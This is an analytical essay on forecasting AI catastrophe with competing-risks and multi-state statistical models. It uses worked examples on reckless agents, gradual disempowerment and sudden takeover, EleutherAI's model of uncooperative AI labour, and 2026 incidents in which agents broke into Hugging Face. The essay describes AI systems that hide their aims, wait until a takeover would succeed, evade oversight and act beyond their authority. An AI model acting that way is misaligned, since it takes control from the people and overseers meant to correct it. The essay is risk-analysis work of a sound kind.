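Three common causes with two values each make eight worlds, so with three scenarios the specialists would have to supply 24 separate hazards, most of them for worlds they have never thought about. A variable is worth adding when it substantially changes the hazards of at least two scenarios and the specialists can say something definite about it. By that standard, the first variable to add to the hard-or-easy variant would be how readily institutions hand over decisions, because it affects disempowerment directly and determines how much an AI attempting a takeover would already control.

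## When one catastrophe comes first and rules out the others

The adviser's totals include every future with at least one catastrophe, whichever comes first. The adviser also needs to know the order of events to say how much of the risk is due to sudden takeover, or how much safer the world would be without it.

### How medical statisticians count deaths

Medical statisticians face the same problem, because a patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer. They call such causes competing risks because any one prevents the others. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) includes an example from Danish health registries. It covers 156,245 people, followed for up to ten years after a first blood clot in a vein to see how many would have a heart attack, a stroke from a blocked artery, or a fatal cardiovascular illness. In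 that time, 48% of the patients died of something else.

The most familiar method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, treats patients who died of other causes as if they could still have a heart attack, and gives a ten-year risk of 30.7%. The Aalen-Johansen estimate, which treats them as no longer able to have one, gives 23.5%. For a comparison group from the general population, in which only 30% died of other causes, the two methods give 23.2% and 20.2%. Ignoring deaths from other causes therefore inflates the estimate most for the people most likely to die of them, and makes the patients' extra risk look like 7.5 percentage points when it is 3.3.

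Applied to AI, the distinction requires two definitions besides the stand-alone probability:

- The hazard of one cause is the probability that a scenario happens in a given year and comes first, given that no catastrophe of any kind has happened before.
- The first-cause probability is the chance that a scenario happens by a date and happens before all the others. Statisticians call it the cumulative incidence.

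Let *X*ᵢ be the date on which scenario *i* would happen if nothing else came first. By the end of year *T*, the stand-alone probability is

*F*ᵢ(*T*) = P(*X*ᵢ ≤ *T*),

and the first-cause probability is

*C*ᵢ(*T*) = P(*X*ᵢ ≤ *T*, and *X*ᵢ is the earliest of all the dates).

A forecaster can also build the first-cause probability up year by year. If *S*(*t* − 1) is the chance of reaching year *t* without any catastrophe, and *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the hazard of cause *i* in that year, then

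*C*ᵢ(*T*) = Σₜ *S*(*t* − 1) *h*ᵢ(*t*), with *t* running from 1 to *T*.

The first-cause probabilities of all the scenarios add up to the total risk, 1 − *S*(*T*), because every future with a catastrophe has exactly one first catastrophe and so counts toward exactly one scenario. Stand-alone probabilities don't add up this way because one future can count toward several scenarios.

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that the gap between an event's stand-alone and first-cause probabilities, as a fraction of the stand-alone probability, equals the chance that something else came first in the futures where the event would otherwise have happened. The gap can't be negative, so using the stand-alone probability in place of the first-cause one can overstate the risk but never understate it. Researchers often make this mistake. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of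 50 medical papers in which 70% involved competing risks, and more than half of the papers handled them inadequately.

### The ten-year example, finished

On the fast trajectory, the chance of reaching year 5 without a catastrophe is 92.3%. All three hazards (1%, 2% and 5%) apply in that year, so the chance that at least one scenario then happens is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 7.8%. The adviser divides this roughly in proportion to the hazards, giving 1.0%, 1.9% and 4.9%. (The exact shares are proportional to −ln(1 − *h*), assuming each hazard is spread evenly over the year.) After multiplying by 92.3%, year 5 adds 0.9, 1.8 and 4.5 percentage points to the three scenarios' probabilities of happening first.

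Repeating this for every year, and averaging the two trajectories at the end, produces the dated totals.

| By the end of | Reckless agent first | Gradual disempowerment first | Sudden takeover first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Year 5 | 4.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| Year 10 | 8.8% | 10.8% | 11.2% | 30.8% |

Combining the scenarios within each trajectory also gave 30.8%, because working out which catastrophe comes first only divides the total among the scenarios.

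The stand-alone figures for year 10 were 9.6%, 12.3% and 13.2%. The takeover figure falls the most, because another catastrophe comes first in about 15% of the futures that would otherwise have had a takeover. The share for the reckless agent is only 8%, because it is the only catastrophe possible in the first two years, whereas a takeover becomes possible only after the others have been possible for some time.

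The difference grows with the length of the forecast. If the hazards on the fast trajectory continued forever, each stand-alone probability would approach 100% and their sum would approach 300%. The first-cause probabilities would approach 15% for the reckless agent, 27% for disempowerment and 58% for takeover, which add up to 100%. For a two-year forecast in this example, the adviser could ignore the difference.

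### Three numbers for one scenario's share

A minister who hears that the total risk is 30.8% may ask how much of it comes from sudden takeover. Both 13.2% and 11.2% are possible answers. The minister may also mean how far the total would fall if takeovers became impossible. Setting the takeover hazard to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the total to 20.7%, a fall of 10.2 points before rounding.

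Out of 1,000 futures, about 132 would have a takeover within ten years if nothing else came first. In 20 of these, another catastrophe comes first, which leaves 112. In 10 of those 112, another scenario would have followed later in the decade, so preventing the takeover only postpones the catastrophe. Preventing takeovers therefore leaves 102 more futures with no catastrophe during the ten years.

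Each number suits a different purpose. Two forecasters who want to know whether they disagree about takeover should compare stand-alone figures, because these don't depend on their views of the other scenarios. The first-cause figure is takeover's share of the total. The fall in the total measures what a perfect safeguard against takeover would achieve. Subtracting either of the other two numbers from 30.8% would overstate that benefit to the minister.

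The three numbers are close in the original example, but they differ more when the scenarios share a strong common cause, as in the variant where alignment is either hard or easy.

| Scenario | Original: stand-alone | Original: first-cause | Original: fall if removed | Variant: stand-alone | Variant: first-cause | Variant: fall if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless agent | 9.6% | 8.8% | 7.3 points | 8.4% | 6.6% | 3.3 points |
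| Gradual disempowerment | 12.3% | 10.8% | 9.3 points | 10.3% | 6.8% | 3.9 points |
| Sudden takeover | 13.2% | 11.2% | 10.2 points | 9.2% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |

In the variant, takeover has a larger stand-alone probability than the reckless agent but a smaller first-cause probability. Takeover requires both hard alignment and fast progress, and in 28% of the worlds with both, another catastrophe happens before takeover becomes feasible. Eliminating takeovers would reduce the combined risk by only 3.1 points, a third of their 9.2-point stand-alone probability, because another catastrophe usually happens anyway in worlds with hard alignment.

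Toby Ord gives a more extreme example in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020). Two independent risks have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the total risk is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 81 percentage points, to 10%, while removing the smaller one lowers it by one point, to 90%. The larger risk is nine times as probable, but removing it reduces the total by 81 times as much.

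That ratio depends on the risks being independent. Ord thinks one should "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, questions whether this is justified and describes a way to check how much it matters: do the calculation for independent risks, then for fully correlated ones, then for fully anti-correlated ones. For Ord's two risks, the check gives this:

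| How the risks are related | Total | Saved by removing the 90% risk | Saved by removing the 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same future | 100% | 90 points | 10 points |
| They are independent | 91% | 81 points | 1 point |
| The smaller occurs only in futures that also have the larger | 90% | 80 points | 0 points |

The case for dealing with the larger risk first holds under all three assumptions, but whether to spend any money on the smaller risk depends almost entirely on which one is right.

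Ord's effect is weak when every risk is modest. In the original ten-year example, removing any one scenario lowers the total risk by about three quarters of that scenario's stand-alone probability, so the adviser would rank the scenarios the same way using either number. The effect would matter a great deal to someone who thought one scenario was nearly certain.

People don't find it intuitive that a small gain in the odds of surviving the deadlier of two disasters can be worth more than a large gain in the odds of surviving the other. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two disasters that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% of 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 3.2% (4% of 80%). In the paper's first experiment, 783 people each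 divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, trying to minimize the chance that any would happen. They correctly gave more to disasters on which money had more effect, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to disasters that humanity was unlikely to survive.

These were online participants working on invented disasters, so a finance ministry might do better. Still, the adviser should report the fall in the total for each scenario directly, rather than give stand-alone probabilities that the reader would have to multiply.

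### What nobody can learn from which event came first

All these calculations assume that the adviser knows how the scenarios are related. Even watching many civilizations like ours would not settle this. Suppose an observer watches 100 of them for two years, and reckless agents can strike only in year 1 while takeovers can happen only in year 2. Reckless agents destroy 20 civilizations, and takeovers end human control in 20 of the remaining 80. Without the reckless agents, there could have been anywhere from 20 to 40 takeovers, because the observer cannot see what would have happened in year 2 to the 20 civilizations destroyed in year 1.

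| How the scenarios are related | Takeovers the 20 early victims would have had | Stand-alone takeover risk | Fall in the 40% total if reckless agents are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same civilization | 0 | 20% | 20 points |
| Independent | 5 | 25% | 15 points |
| Every early victim was also headed for a takeover | 20 | 40% | 0 points |

All three rows fit the observations perfectly. Watching a million civilizations instead of 100 wouldn't help, because the missing information is what would have happened to civilizations that no longer exist.

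Anastasios Tsiatis (1975) proved a general version of this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. For any set of first-cause probabilities, whatever process produced them, there is a set of independent causes that would produce exactly the same probabilities. A model with independent causes can therefore always match the data, so the match is no evidence that the causes are independent. Tsiatis pointed out that researchers nevertheless often reported such agreement with satisfaction.

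Assuming that the risks are independent can cause a large error. Tsiatis described two hypothetical diseases with constant death rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time when each acts alone. He linked them so that people who would have escaped one disease for a long time tended to die early of the other. By his formulas, the true chance of surviving the first disease alone to age 4 is 67%. An otherwise correct calculation that assumes independence gives 30%, or 57% if the link is a fifth as strong.

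Heckman and Honoré (1989) later showed, in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, that under certain conditions extra information about each case can reveal the connection between the risks. In medicine, this might be each patient's age, weight and smoking habits. The method requires many cases that differ in known ways, but there is only one world in which to observe advanced AI.

The adviser has even less to go on than a doctor with a registry, because no AI catastrophe has happened and so there are no first causes to count. Every input is somebody's judgement. Tsiatis's theorem still matters because it limits which judgements can stand in for others. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data under missing cause of failure* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) calls the hazard of each cause and the cumulative incidence the basic identifiable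 quantities in competing risks studies. If the specialists supply good estimates of either, the adviser can draw the whole dated curve without knowing anything more about how the scenarios are connected.

The chance that each scenario comes first does not determine its stand-alone probability or the effect of removing it. Even if 50 experts agreed exactly on those chances, all three rows of the table would still be possible. To say whether stopping reckless agents would reduce the risk by 20 points or not at all, the experts would have to judge separately how the scenarios share causes.

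Hardly any real policy would set one scenario's hazard to zero and leave the others exactly as they were. Tsiatis quotes another statistician's question about whether people with heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. If they are, a drug that cures heart disease might also prevent pneumonia deaths. Similarly, close monitoring of AI agents would stop some reckless acts and would probably expose some plots, so it would lower the takeover hazard too. Keeping AI out of biology laboratories would block one kind of reckless act but leave most routes to a takeover open. The 10.2 points apply to a safeguard that removes one hazard without changing the others, and nobody knows how to build one. A proposal for a real safeguard needs its own estimate of its effect on each hazard.

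### When preemption is real

The ten-year example assumes that the first catastrophe prevents all later ones. This is certainly true of extinction but less clear for the other outcomes. Sørensen and colleagues describe a parallel in semi-competing risks, where only one of two events rules out the other. For instance, death rules out a later stroke, but a patient can have a stroke and die years afterwards.

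Losing control doesn't rule out a later catastrophe. People who lose their influence gradually and irreversibly may still be alive when AI systems seize power openly, or when a reckless agent releases a virus. Survivors of a takeover could still be killed later, and another AI could still overthrow the one in charge.

Whether an earlier catastrophe rules out a later one depends on what the curve counts. If it counts the end of human control, a second takeover adds nothing, because people have already lost control. Christiano, for example, counted a later takeover by AI-built AI only in futures with no earlier takeover. If the curve counts extinction, an earlier loss of control is a step toward extinction and doesn't rule it out.

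Suppose that out of 1,000 possible futures, AI systems take control and leave people alive in 100, and a virus kills everyone in another 50. In 30 of the 100 futures under AI rule, the AI systems later let everyone die out. The risk of losing control is 15%, counting extinction as a loss of control. The risk of extinction is 8%, but a forecaster who stops following each future after its first catastrophe will underestimate it at 5%, even if their forecasts are consistent with each other.

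A partial loss of control does not rule out the other scenarios. If AI systems run one country's government but the rest of the world could still reverse this, control has not been lost for good by the adviser's definition. Different AI systems could still take over elsewhere, for example, so the adviser should keep futures with only a partial loss among those still at risk. Removing them would understate the later hazards, while Kaplan-Meier overstates heart attacks, but both errors come from miscounting who is still in danger. This mistake is most likely with gradual disempowerment, because it may be hard to say when a partial loss has become complete. An adviser who is unsure could run the calculation twice, once with the doubtful cases removed and once with them kept.

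The choice also affects how much the total means. *Total existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that comparing risks by their contribution to a total assumes that the outcomes are about equally bad. The usual defense is that extinction and permanent collapse are both so much worse than a flourishing future that the difference between them is small by comparison. The entry makes an exception for catastrophes that create suffering on an enormous scale. Even without such a catastrophe, someone concerned mainly with people now alive would care whether the future ends in peaceful disempowerment or a lethal virus.

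### A drop in one scenario that may mean little

Surveys can unintentionally conflate the two kinds of probability. In the 2021 survey that assumed an AI catastrophe and divided the probability among several scenarios, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The most obvious explanation is that they had become more skeptical that one system would rapidly outstrip the rest.

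The survey's designers suggested that respondents may instead have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first, while finding a rapid takeover no less plausible than before. Respondents weren't asked for their reasons, so this is unconfirmed, but the ten-year example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a forecaster becomes three times as worried about reckless agents and gradual disempowerment, raising their hazards to 3% and 6%, but keeps the hazard for takeover at 5%. The first-cause probability of takeover falls from 11.2% to 8.1%. Its share of all catastrophes, which is closer to what respondents were asked for, falls from 36% to 14%. The stand-alone probability stays at 13.2%.

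Someone who read that fall as good news about takeovers would have it backwards. The forecaster's total risk has risen from 31% to 56%.

Even careful sources can leave it unclear whether their estimates are first-cause or stand-alone probabilities. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from unaligned AI and about one in six from all causes. The separate estimates in his table add up to roughly 19%, slightly more than one in six. First-cause probabilities would have to add up to the total, so these may be stand-alone figures. The difference may instead come from rounding, since Ord rounds heavily and aims only for the right order of magnitude.

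It is also unclear which threats Ord's one in ten covers. He concentrates on an AI system seizing control, then mentions other threats, including a slow slide into a future run by AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, gives three readings. The figure might cover all these threats, it might cover only some because the rest are negligible, or it might leave out some that are also serious, in which case Ord's total risk from AI would be higher than one in ten. Treating the figure as a takeover estimate and adding a separate one for disempowerment would be right on the third reading but would count some futures twice on the first.

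### How to word the question

The question "What is the chance of an AI takeover by the end of year 10?" leaves unclear how to treat futures in which something else happens first. Some forecasters will exclude those futures, others will answer as if the other event couldn't happen, and most probably won't think about them at all. The adviser can avoid this by writing the competing events into the question. The last column gives the answers for the ten-year example.

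| What the adviser wants | Question for the forecaster | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | What is the chance that at least one of the three catastrophes has happened by the end of year 10? | 30.8% |
| First-cause probability | What is the chance that a sudden takeover happens by the end of year 10 and that neither of the other catastrophes has happened before it? | 11.2% |
| Stand-alone probability | Imagine that the other two catastrophes cannot happen, but that AI progress and the difficulty of alignment are as uncertain as you now think them. What is the chance of a sudden takeover by the end of year 10? | 13.2% |
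| Effect of removal | Imagine that sudden takeovers cannot happen and that nothing else changes. What is the chance that at least one of the other two has happened by the end of year 10? | 20.7%, a fall of 10.2 points |

The wording about AI progress and alignment in the stand-alone question matters because, without it, a forecaster might answer a different question. They might reasonably infer that a world free of reckless agents must be one where alignment turned out to be easy, and lower their takeover estimate.

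Asking for several of these numbers also lets the adviser check them against one another. For any scenario, the fall in the total can't exceed the first-cause probability, which can't exceed the stand-alone probability, which can't exceed the total. In the example, these four figures for takeover are 10.2, 11.2, 13.2 and 30.8. The first-cause probabilities for all the scenarios must also add up to the total. A specialist who gives takeover a 15% chance of coming first but a 12% stand-alone chance has misunderstood one of the questions.

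Asking specialists how likely their scenario is to come first also forces them to guess about scenarios outside their field. The adviser can instead ask them for yearly hazards in each possible world, as with the shared causes, given that no catastrophe of any kind has happened yet, and then work out the order of events from their answers.

The three answers the adviser originally received, 10%, 8% and 5%, did not specify whether they were first-cause or stand-alone probabilities. If all three were first-cause probabilities, and the specialists agreed on what counted as a catastrophe and how to date it, then the sum of 23% was correct. If they were stand-alone probabilities, the total could be anything from 10% to 23%. The takeover specialist may well have given one kind and the other two specialists the other, and the adviser can only find out by asking them.

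## Earlier events that raise or lower later risk

The world will probably carry on after most of the things that go wrong with AI, but these events can make the following years more or less dangerous. For example, a ministry might hand its work to AI systems and struggle for years to take it back, or an agent might break into a company and get caught. Working out which catastrophe comes first treats every event as an ending, and the adviser's three curves leave out these effects on later risk.

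### States and the moves between them

Medical statisticians handle this kind of problem with multi-state models. A patient is always in one of several states, such as healthy, ill or dead, and the hazard of moving to another state depends on the current one. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial with 929 colon cancer patients. The cancer returned in 468 of them, and 452 died, 414 of those after a recurrence. About 88% of the patients whose cancer returned died during the study, compared with 8% of the others, so the overall death rate of 49% is a poor estimate for either group.

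A simple diagram for AI would have four boxes. In the normal state, people run their main institutions and developers work under ordinary rules. One arrow leads from there to a partly disempowered state, in which AI systems run much of government and industry but people could still reverse this. Another leads to an alarmed state, in which a frightening incident has brought tight controls. Both of these states have arrows back to normal, because people can reclaim decisions and alarm can wear off. All three states have an arrow to the fourth, permanent loss of human control, which has no arrows out.

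The simplest calculation assumes that the world enters one of the middle states before year 5 of the ten-year example and stays there. Takeover becomes feasible at year 5 on the fast trajectory. Changing the takeover hazard leaves the slow-trajectory total at 18.3%.

| Takeover hazard from year 5 | Total risk by year 10, fast trajectory | Total risk by year 10, both trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled, to 10% a year | 59.1% | 38.7% |
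| Unchanged, at 5% a year | 43.4% | 30.8% |
| Halved, to 2.5% a year | 33.9% | 26.1% |

Doubling the hazard adds more risk than halving it removes, so an adviser who considered the two equally likely would put the fast-trajectory total at 46.5%, not 43.4%. The total also depends on when the hazard changes. If it doubled only in year 8, the total would be 51.9%.

A fuller version lets the world move back and forth. Suppose that it starts year 1 in the normal state and can change state at the end of each year, with these invented figures:

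| State | Takeover hazard from year 5 | Yearly chance of changing state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 10% to partly disempowered, 10% to alarmed |
| Partly disempowered | 10% | 10% back to normal |
| Alarmed and tightly controlled | 2.5% | 25% back to normal |

The other two hazards stay at 1% and 2% in every state. This is a simplification because a partly disempowered world is surely closer to losing the rest of its influence.

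The calculation goes year by year. If *p*ₖ(*t* − 1) is the chance that the world is in state *k* at the end of one year, and *m*ₖₗ(*t*) is the chance that it moves from there to state *l* by the end of the next, then

*p*ₗ(*t*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ(*t* − 1) *m*ₖₗ(*t*).

The risk curve is the chance of being in the lost state. On the fast trajectory it reaches 46.7% by year 10. It would reach 41.0% with alarms but no partial disempowerment, and 49.5% with partial disempowerment but no alarms. The alarms help only a little, partly because they wear off. If they lasted forever, the 41.0% figure would fall to 38.8%.

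Separate curves can't represent this, because the takeover hazard in a given year depends on what has happened before. Averaging the hazard over the states gives about 6% a year, and a curve built from that average would have the right total, but no world in the model faces a 6% hazard. If no catastrophe has happened by the start of year 7, the chance of one by the end of year 10 is 23% in an alarmed world, 29% in a normal one and 40% in a partly disempowered one, while the averaged curve gives 31% for all three. The averaged curve would also be wrong as soon as a new policy made one of the states more common.

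The takeover specialist can't fix this alone, because to give an average hazard they would have to guess how likely partial disempowerment is, which is another specialist's subject. The adviser should instead ask the takeover specialist for the hazard within each state, and ask other people how often the world changes state.

This version also assumes that only the current state matters, which statisticians call the Markov property. In a semi-Markov model, the hazard can also depend on how long the patient has been in the state. That would suit alarms better, because inspectors who started last month are probably more vigilant than inspectors who have found nothing for six years.

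### How lost influence could help a takeover

Partial disempowerment lowers the ability that a takeover requires, and it can also change whether an AI tries. An AI that rebels only if its chance of success is above 60% will do nothing while governments are alert and hold most of the power. It might act once governments are less alert and less powerful, even though its own goals and abilities haven't changed.

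*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes how a threat can damage people's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal organization takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, and each success makes the next one easier. People may become less able to understand the problem, act on it, or work together. This usually weakens their response to other threats too, just as HIV destroys the immune system and lets otherwise minor infections kill the patient. By analogy, a society that has lost the habit of running itself would be more exposed to a takeover or a reckless agent.

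In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues that harms AI could cause, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the concentration of wealth, would be much worse together than in isolation. On his view, if cyberattacks alone did 10 units of damage and disinformation alone did 5, the two together would do far more than 15.

The main reason is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

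- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Constant emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from the harms, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it hard for people to agree on what is wrong.

Bales thinks a takeover is more plausible in a society in this condition than in a healthy one. AI systems would already hold more power, so an attempt would be less risky for them, and people would be slower to recognize the danger and agree on a response. He adds that concentrated power may be easier to capture because a single strike can be enough. Some historians give this as a reason why the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more dispersed.

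Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. He focuses on harmful interactions because he wants to understand how AI could go badly wrong, and he gives less space to helpful ones. In two footnotes he grants that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, and that a crisis might make people more wary of a takeover. He doubts that this wariness would leave people better off overall, since a weakened society would struggle to act on it.

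Bales assumes that change is slow enough for people to keep up with and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. The effect should be strongest on a slow trajectory because institutions need time to decay. On that trajectory, most of the added risk in the ten-year example would come after year 10. As with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, only part of the damage belongs on a curve for misalignment.

### EleutherAI's model of control over AI development

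To use a multi-state model, the adviser needs some idea of how fast the world moves toward a weakened state. A 2026 model from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, covers one part of this, the development of AI itself. The model, whose main author is David Johnston, divides the AI labour that builds new AI into two competing pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative labour makes that generation harder to oversee. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind of labour.

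Cooperative AI and human developers also produce some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. In the central version of the model, this is about 6% of what they produce. Developers find and fix some of it. The output of new uncooperative labour is

*F* = (1 − *O*)(*L* + *kq*),

where *O* is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, *L* is leakage, *q* is the uncooperative pool's share of AI labour, and *k* measures how well that pool reproduces itself compared with the cooperative one. The central value of *k* is 1, which gives neither pool an advantage. The share *q* then drifts toward the uncooperative fraction of all new production.

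At the start, the uncooperative share *q* is 5% and human labour is five times as large as AI labour. The uncooperative pool therefore does less than 1% of all the work, and nearly all new misbehaviour comes from leakage. As AI labour grows and human labour doesn't, the pool's own reproduction matters more. In the central version, *q* rises to about 25% and stays there.

EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, and fixing known problems about six times as fast would each keep the share below 10%. When the modellers drew the uncertain inputs at random, only 35% of the runs stayed below 10% in the long run.

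Loss of control is smooth in this model, but not always slow. EleutherAI measures progress from parity, the point at which AI labour doubles the speed of AI development. The central path crosses the 10% line about 1.4 years after parity and reaches 20% more than five years after parity. Other failures are usually faster. Among the runs that end above 20%, half cross that level within about 1.4 years of parity. The fastest quarter cross it within about five months, and the slowest quarter take more than three years.

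These times assume that AI labour doubles every five months and that AI starts out speeding up developers by about 20%, which puts parity roughly a year away. The 20% figure may already be out of date. The AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic, which by EleutherAI's measure would put AI labour there at 70% of parity, less than three months from reaching it. Other companies may be well behind.

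The failure is gradual partly because the modellers assumed that leakage stays constant. A sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure, which might be easier to notice. New uncooperative systems need time to learn to hide, so misbehaviour would rise visibly before they succeeded. A gradual failure might give no such warning. For every good run, the modellers found a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's.

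#### Putting the model on a risk curve

An adviser could use the 10% line to decide when the world has moved into a more dangerous state. Doctors divide gradual processes in a similar way. In an arthritis study that Gorfine and colleagues use, patients with one to four damaged joints are in one state and patients with five to nine are in the next. Patients are examined only every couple of years, so nobody knows exactly when each one changed state. The date of crossing the 10% line would also be uncertain if AI companies audited their systems only occasionally.

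EleutherAI's model measures time by the growth of AI labour, not by dates, so the adviser could attach it to either a fast or a slow trajectory. If 65% of fast worlds crossed the high-risk threshold before year 5, and crossing it doubled the takeover hazard, the fast-trajectory total would be about 54% instead of 43.4%. The doubling is invented, because the model has no takeover hazard, and nobody knows how much more dangerous the world is when 25% of AI labour is uncooperative than when 5% is. The 65% is also not a probability of catastrophe, since a high-risk run could go on for years without one.

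The model also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which EleutherAI says is outside its scope. If people lost their influence to perfectly cooperative AI systems, the uncooperative share would not change. The model omits reckless agents too, though a higher leakage rate would presumably produce more of them. Because it assumes that policy never changes, it has nothing like an alarmed state.

EleutherAI lists many other limits. Its model works best while the uncooperative pool is small, so the central result of 25% is less reliable. The model also assumes all present misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which mostly isn't true yet. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. On the other hand, leakage and reproduction could vary over time, and a brief bad spell can do lasting damage. Adding that variation lowered the proportion of safe runs from 35% to between 20%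 and 29%. EleutherAI presents the figures as a demonstration of method, and they are best read that way.

### What an alarm can do

titotal expected premature attacks to frighten governments into action, which in the multi-state model would move the world into the alarmed state. For that to happen, an attack has to be serious enough to frighten people and still fail. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* imagines an AI that takes over North Korea before anyone stops it, but considers such cases unlikely. Few systems would be able to do that much damage and still be too weak to win, and a system in that narrow range would probably realize it and wait.

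That is a good argument about competent planners, but a reckless AI would not wait until it was likely to succeed. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that AI abilities are very uneven, so a system that is very good at one part of a takeover could overestimate its ability at the rest. An AI might also attempt a takeover early because it expects its values to change before it is strong enough to win.

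Even a frightening AI failure might not change much. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which supports an immediate halt to advances in general AI, lists what is needed for an incident to lead to effective action. The incident has to happen early enough and be sudden, vivid and surprising. People have to blame AI for it, and the blame has to turn them against further AI development. A workable policy also has to be ready.

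An AI-assisted pandemic might fail several of these tests. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to make the virus, and the search for a vaccine would be a reason to develop AI faster. A disaster on that scale could also leave governments too overwhelmed to regulate AI. The world could then be both alarmed and weakened, which might justify a separate state in the model.

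Smaller incidents can become routine. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* applies the normalization of deviance, an idea from the study of industrial accidents. When nothing terrible immediately follows a warning, people with a reason to ignore warnings learn to do so. The world then stays in the normal state, with the same hazards as before, or slightly higher ones if people relax.

If an alarm does bring tight controls, their effect depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks to the pace of AI development. While a pause lasts, it removes the step risk of training a stronger model, but the state risk from existing models continues. Merely slowing down can add risk, because the same gains in ability take more months, each with its own state risk.

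Slower progress therefore helps mainly if researchers use the time. In the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36, which would cut the 5% takeover hazard in the ten-year example to 1.8%. The knowledge would also remain useful after the alarm wore off, whereas a restriction stops working once lifted. But as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, and the whole benefit depends on that number.

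An alarm is also evidence that the risk is higher than previously thought. In the hard-or-easy variant, an incident like the one at Hugging Face raised the total risk from 18.4% to 24.5%. If the response then halved every hazard from the start, the total would fall to 17.0%, slightly below its level before the incident. A forecaster who compared only the 18.4% and the 17.0% would wrongly conclude that the controls had done almost nothing.

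### The evidence since the 2026 incidents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face met some of the conditions for an effective alarm. It was sudden, and nobody could seriously dispute the role of AI, because the agents were OpenAI's own. But it wasn't vivid for most people, who lost nothing they could see. By contrast, a 2021 ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying. A cyberattack on water utilities in Minnesota, in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, disrupted a service that people rely on, but according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

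Outsiders' access at OpenAI changed. The outside investigators' report gave other developers a detailed account of how the break-in happened, which could lower the hazard of similar incidents if they act on it.

By November there were also specific proposals for slowing AI development. Gan describes four from the AI Futures Project: a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a delay before companies can use new models for AI research, and a monthly cap on the catastrophic risk each company may create. Dario Amodei has also argued for slowing down, to gain a year or two for safety work. These proposals don't lower any hazard until somebody adopts them and checks that companies comply.

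Reckless incidents continued after July, including the October actions against Epoch AI's website and the email scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November. These cases are weak evidence that the July alarm achieved nothing. The October agents had an impossible task, so their behavior shows what agents do under pressure, not how often companies let it happen. OpenAI reported the email scripts in November, but the behavior may have begun earlier.

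The number of known incidents can also rise while the hazard falls, because people are looking harder. EleutherAI found that scores for misaligned behaviour tended to go up when Anthropic retested the same models with newer audits. A fairer comparison would give later models the July test, with the controls that companies have added since. To make such comparisons possible, EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, audits and records of the conditions in which developers used them.

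None of this measures the takeover hazard directly. Stopping agents from breaking into websites might do little against an AI that hides its aims and waits. A forecaster could reasonably give a one-in-five chance that the response to the 2026 incidents permanently halves the takeover hazard, and assume no change otherwise. On the fast trajectory, that would lower the ten-year total from 43.4% to 41.5%.
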